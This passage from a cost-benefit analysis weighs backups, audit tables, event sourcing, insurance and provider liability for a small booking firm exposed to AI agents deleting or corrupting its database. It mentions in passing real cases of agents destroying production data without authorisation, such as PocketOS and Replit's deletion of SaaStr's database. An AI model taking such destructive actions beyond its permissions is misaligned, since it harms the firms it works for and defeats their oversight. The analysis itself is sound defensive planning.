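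The 1% figure depends on someone testing the backup. If an untested copy has a one-in-four chance of being unusable, the chance of total loss is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, and the firm gives up $4,000 of the $19,000.

Nobody knows what share of firms lose a database to an AI agent each year. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) is based on a survey of 445 IT and security professionals, 47% of whom reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. If about one in nine of those incidents was a deleted database, the rate would be close to 5%, but the survey had no question about that. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The respondents came from organizations of all sizes, not just small firms.

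Figures for small firms are scarcer. The insurer HSB found that 74% of small and mid-sized businesses use AI, but many may use it only to write advertisements. Evidence about their backups is mostly anecdotal, such as the case of the Railway customer who lost the science-class bookings and had no backup in the dashboard.

The 20% is uncertain too. It is close to the 23% of file accidents with a known outcome in which Zhong and colleagues found that all the data was permanently lost, but most of those happened on individual computers. Changing the assumptions changes the value of the separate backup considerably:

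| Assumptions | Saved each year | Incident rate above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $19,000 | 0.0016 |
| Incident rate of 0.5% instead of 5% | $1,900 | 0.0016 |
| Business worth $200,000 | $1,900 | 0.016 |
| Only a 2% chance of total loss without it | $1,000 | 0.03 |
| Business worth $200,000 and only a 2% chance of total loss | $100 | 0.3 |

In the last case the firm shouldn't spend $600 a year. It could still pay Backblaze about $24 a year to store 60 nightly copies and have a program check them.

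### Event sourcing at $45,000 a year

Suppose event sourcing takes a quarter of one engineer's time, or 450 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that is $45,000. With the separate backup in place, deletions cost the firm only $1,500 a year, so event sourcing can't save more than that on them. The firm would need 1.5 deletions a year to justify event sourcing even if it prevented the entire loss from each one, which it wouldn't, because an agent can delete the event log.

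Event sourcing is more useful against silent corruption, which the formula leaves out. Suppose it takes 40 hours to repair an agent's mistaken edits by comparing restored copies, 10 hours with an audit table, and 5 hours with event sourcing. The yearly repair costs would be:

| Mistakes a year | Ordinary tables | Audit table | Event sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 12 | $48,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
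| 50 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |

At one mistake a month, event sourcing saves $42,000 compared with ordinary tables, which nearly covers its cost, but only $6,000 compared with an audit table. Many arguments for event sourcing leave out the audit table, which is cheaper.

If the advocates are right that AI can do the hard parts, the $45,000 cost of event sourcing will fall. But for a firm with one such mistake a year and no audit table, event sourcing would save at most $5,000 ($3,500 in repairs and the $1,500 from deletions). The cost would have to fall by almost 90% for the firm to break even.

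### Firms that should choose differently

If a firm's agents edit live data all day, they may make 50 mistakes a year that need repair. Event sourcing would then save the firm $25,000 more than an audit table would. That isn't enough to pay for converting the whole program, but it would pay for converting only the bookings, as Dudycz suggests, if that cost $15,000. At that price, the firm would break even at 30 mistakes a year. It should also ask whether agents that make a serious mistake every week should be able to edit live data.

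Each lost record costs more at a firm that handles money. If such a firm relied on a nightly backup and had to make good 300 lost payments of $500 each, it would lose $150,000. At a 5% annual incident rate, the expected loss is $7,500 a year. Point-in-time recovery would remove almost all of that, so it would be worth buying even at the $1,200 a year that Supabase once charged. The booking firm would save only $300 a year, so it should pay for point-in-time recovery at Neon's price of about $12 but not at Supabase's.

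The loss of health records is harder to estimate in money, because a missing allergy entry can injure a patient. A firm that keeps health records should also check whether its host's terms exclude them from recovery, as Neon's do for deleted health-data projects.

Some firms need a complete history anyway. AWS's *Event sourcing pattern* recommends event sourcing for firms that need an audit record of everything that happens in a system, and Voss makes an exception for banking, accounting and other regulated work. If such a firm would otherwise spend $35,000 a year on a separate audit trail, event sourcing costs it only $10,000 more, and would pay for itself at 20 mistakes a year instead of 90.

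### Insurance

A firm may not be able to rely on insurance for what it can't recover. Cyber insurance commonly covers the cost of restoring systems and the income lost during an outage. But payment often depends on defined terms such as "unauthorized access", as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). If an agent deletes a database with the firm's own token, the deletion may not count as unauthorized access. Salangsang (2026) calls this "the PocketOS problem" in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*.

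Reports on the insurance market seem to conflict because they concern different types of policy. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviews Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers. She says insurers are removing AI coverage from their policies faster than they are adding it. By mid-2026, there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, though Kenneally cautions that an insurer may file an exclusion without using it. General liability policies cover injuries, damaged property and advertising claims, so the exclusions matter little to a firm that has lost its own database.

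Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policy wording instead of adding exclusions. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* likewise describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover. It reports more restrictions in technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims from customers when a firm's software fails. The booking firm would need that policy if a salon sued over lost appointments.

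Some insurers advertise cover for AI, but it may not extend to data destroyed by a firm's own agent. Coalition's *AI Coverage* promises "No AI exclusions", yet its example of an AI security failure involves an attacker. HSB's new policy covers small businesses against claims by other people for injury, damaged property or copyright infringement, and its description doesn't mention a firm's own lost data. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, HSB sells the policy only through other insurers.

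*CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the analytics firm CyberCube drew up a grid of six kinds of AI loss and eleven types of policy, but left all 66 squares blank because coverage depends on each insurer's wording. The booking firm can ask its insurer in writing whether the policy pays if the firm's own agent deletes data using a valid token, with no attacker involved. It should also ask about the limit for AI claims, because a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for one, according to Salangsang.

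If the firm has a 50% chance of collecting that $500,000 after a total loss, the expected payout is $250,000. This part of the policy is then worth 0.05 × 0.20 × $250,000 = $2,500 a year without a separate backup, and $125 with one. The firm may still want insurance against attackers and lawsuits, but for deletions the backup is much better value and also restores the bookings.

### What the agent's provider owes

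If an agent destroys a firm's data, the company that supplies the agent will probably pay very little. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a firm that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, reports that Anthropic's terms exclude lost data and lost revenue, although European courts might not enforce this fully. Replit's chief executive promised a refund after Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database, but he did so voluntarily.

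Hua and colleagues propose that providers deposit money in advance and promise, for example, that their agent won't take a destructive action without permission. The agent's harness records each action and each permission. If a customer reports a broken promise, an independent verifier checks the record, and the customer receives a fixed sum.

In tests, the system detected violations in 64% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 80% after the researchers made the agents record permissions and actions in a more structured form. The system's false-positive rate was about 7%. The scheme would suit a case like PocketOS, where nobody had authorized the deletion. Grigorev would probably have received nothing, because he let the agent run the command.

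### Which measures to take first

The table ranks the measures for the booking firm by how much loss they avoid for each dollar spent. The costs include assumed hours of work at $100 an hour. The first row starts from a firm with no separate backup. Every other row assumes that the firm has a separate backup but no other measure, and that one mistaken edit a year needs repair. The savings overlap, so the firm can't add them up.

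| Measure | Hours in the first year | Cost | Loss avoided in a year | Avoided per dollar | Avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked backup in a separate account, with test restores | 5 | $600 | $19,000 | $32 | $3,800 |
| Removing live credentials from agents' machines | 4 | $400 | $1,200 | $3.00 | $300 |
| Point-in-time recovery at Neon's price | 1 | $112 | $300 | $2.68 | $300 |
| A person's approval for destructive commands | 3.3 | $333 | $750 | $2.25 | $225 |
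| Audit table | 16 | $1,600 | $3,000 | $1.88 | $188 |
| Event sourcing for bookings only | 150 | $15,000 | $5,000 at most | $0.33 | $33 |
| Event sourcing for everything | 450 | $45,000 | $5,000 at most | $0.11 | $11 |

Even if the backup took three days to set up instead of an afternoon, it would still rank first, avoiding more than $7 of loss for each dollar spent.

The row for credentials is based on a guess that removing them prevents four deletions in five, and one forgotten token could make that figure far too optimistic. If the guess is right, removing them before setting up the backup would avoid $16,400 in losses for $400, or $41 per dollar spent, which is a better return than the backup's. But the backup also protects against staff mistakes and intruders. The two jobs together take about nine hours, so the firm can do both in the same week.

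The row for approvals is based on 100 requests a year, at two minutes each, and on approvals halving the number of deletions. If the agent also asked about harmless commands, and approvals took ten minutes every working day, they would cost about $4,200 a year, which is more than they save.

Safer tools aren't in the table because their cost depends on when the firm adopts them. A new program can start with Prisma 8 at almost no cost. Converting an old one could take weeks, and at the end of July Prisma 8 still lacked some features of Prisma 7. Railway's 48-hour delay is free for its customers. If it prevented half of total losses, it would be worth $10,000 a year to a firm without a separate backup and $500 a year to a firm with one.
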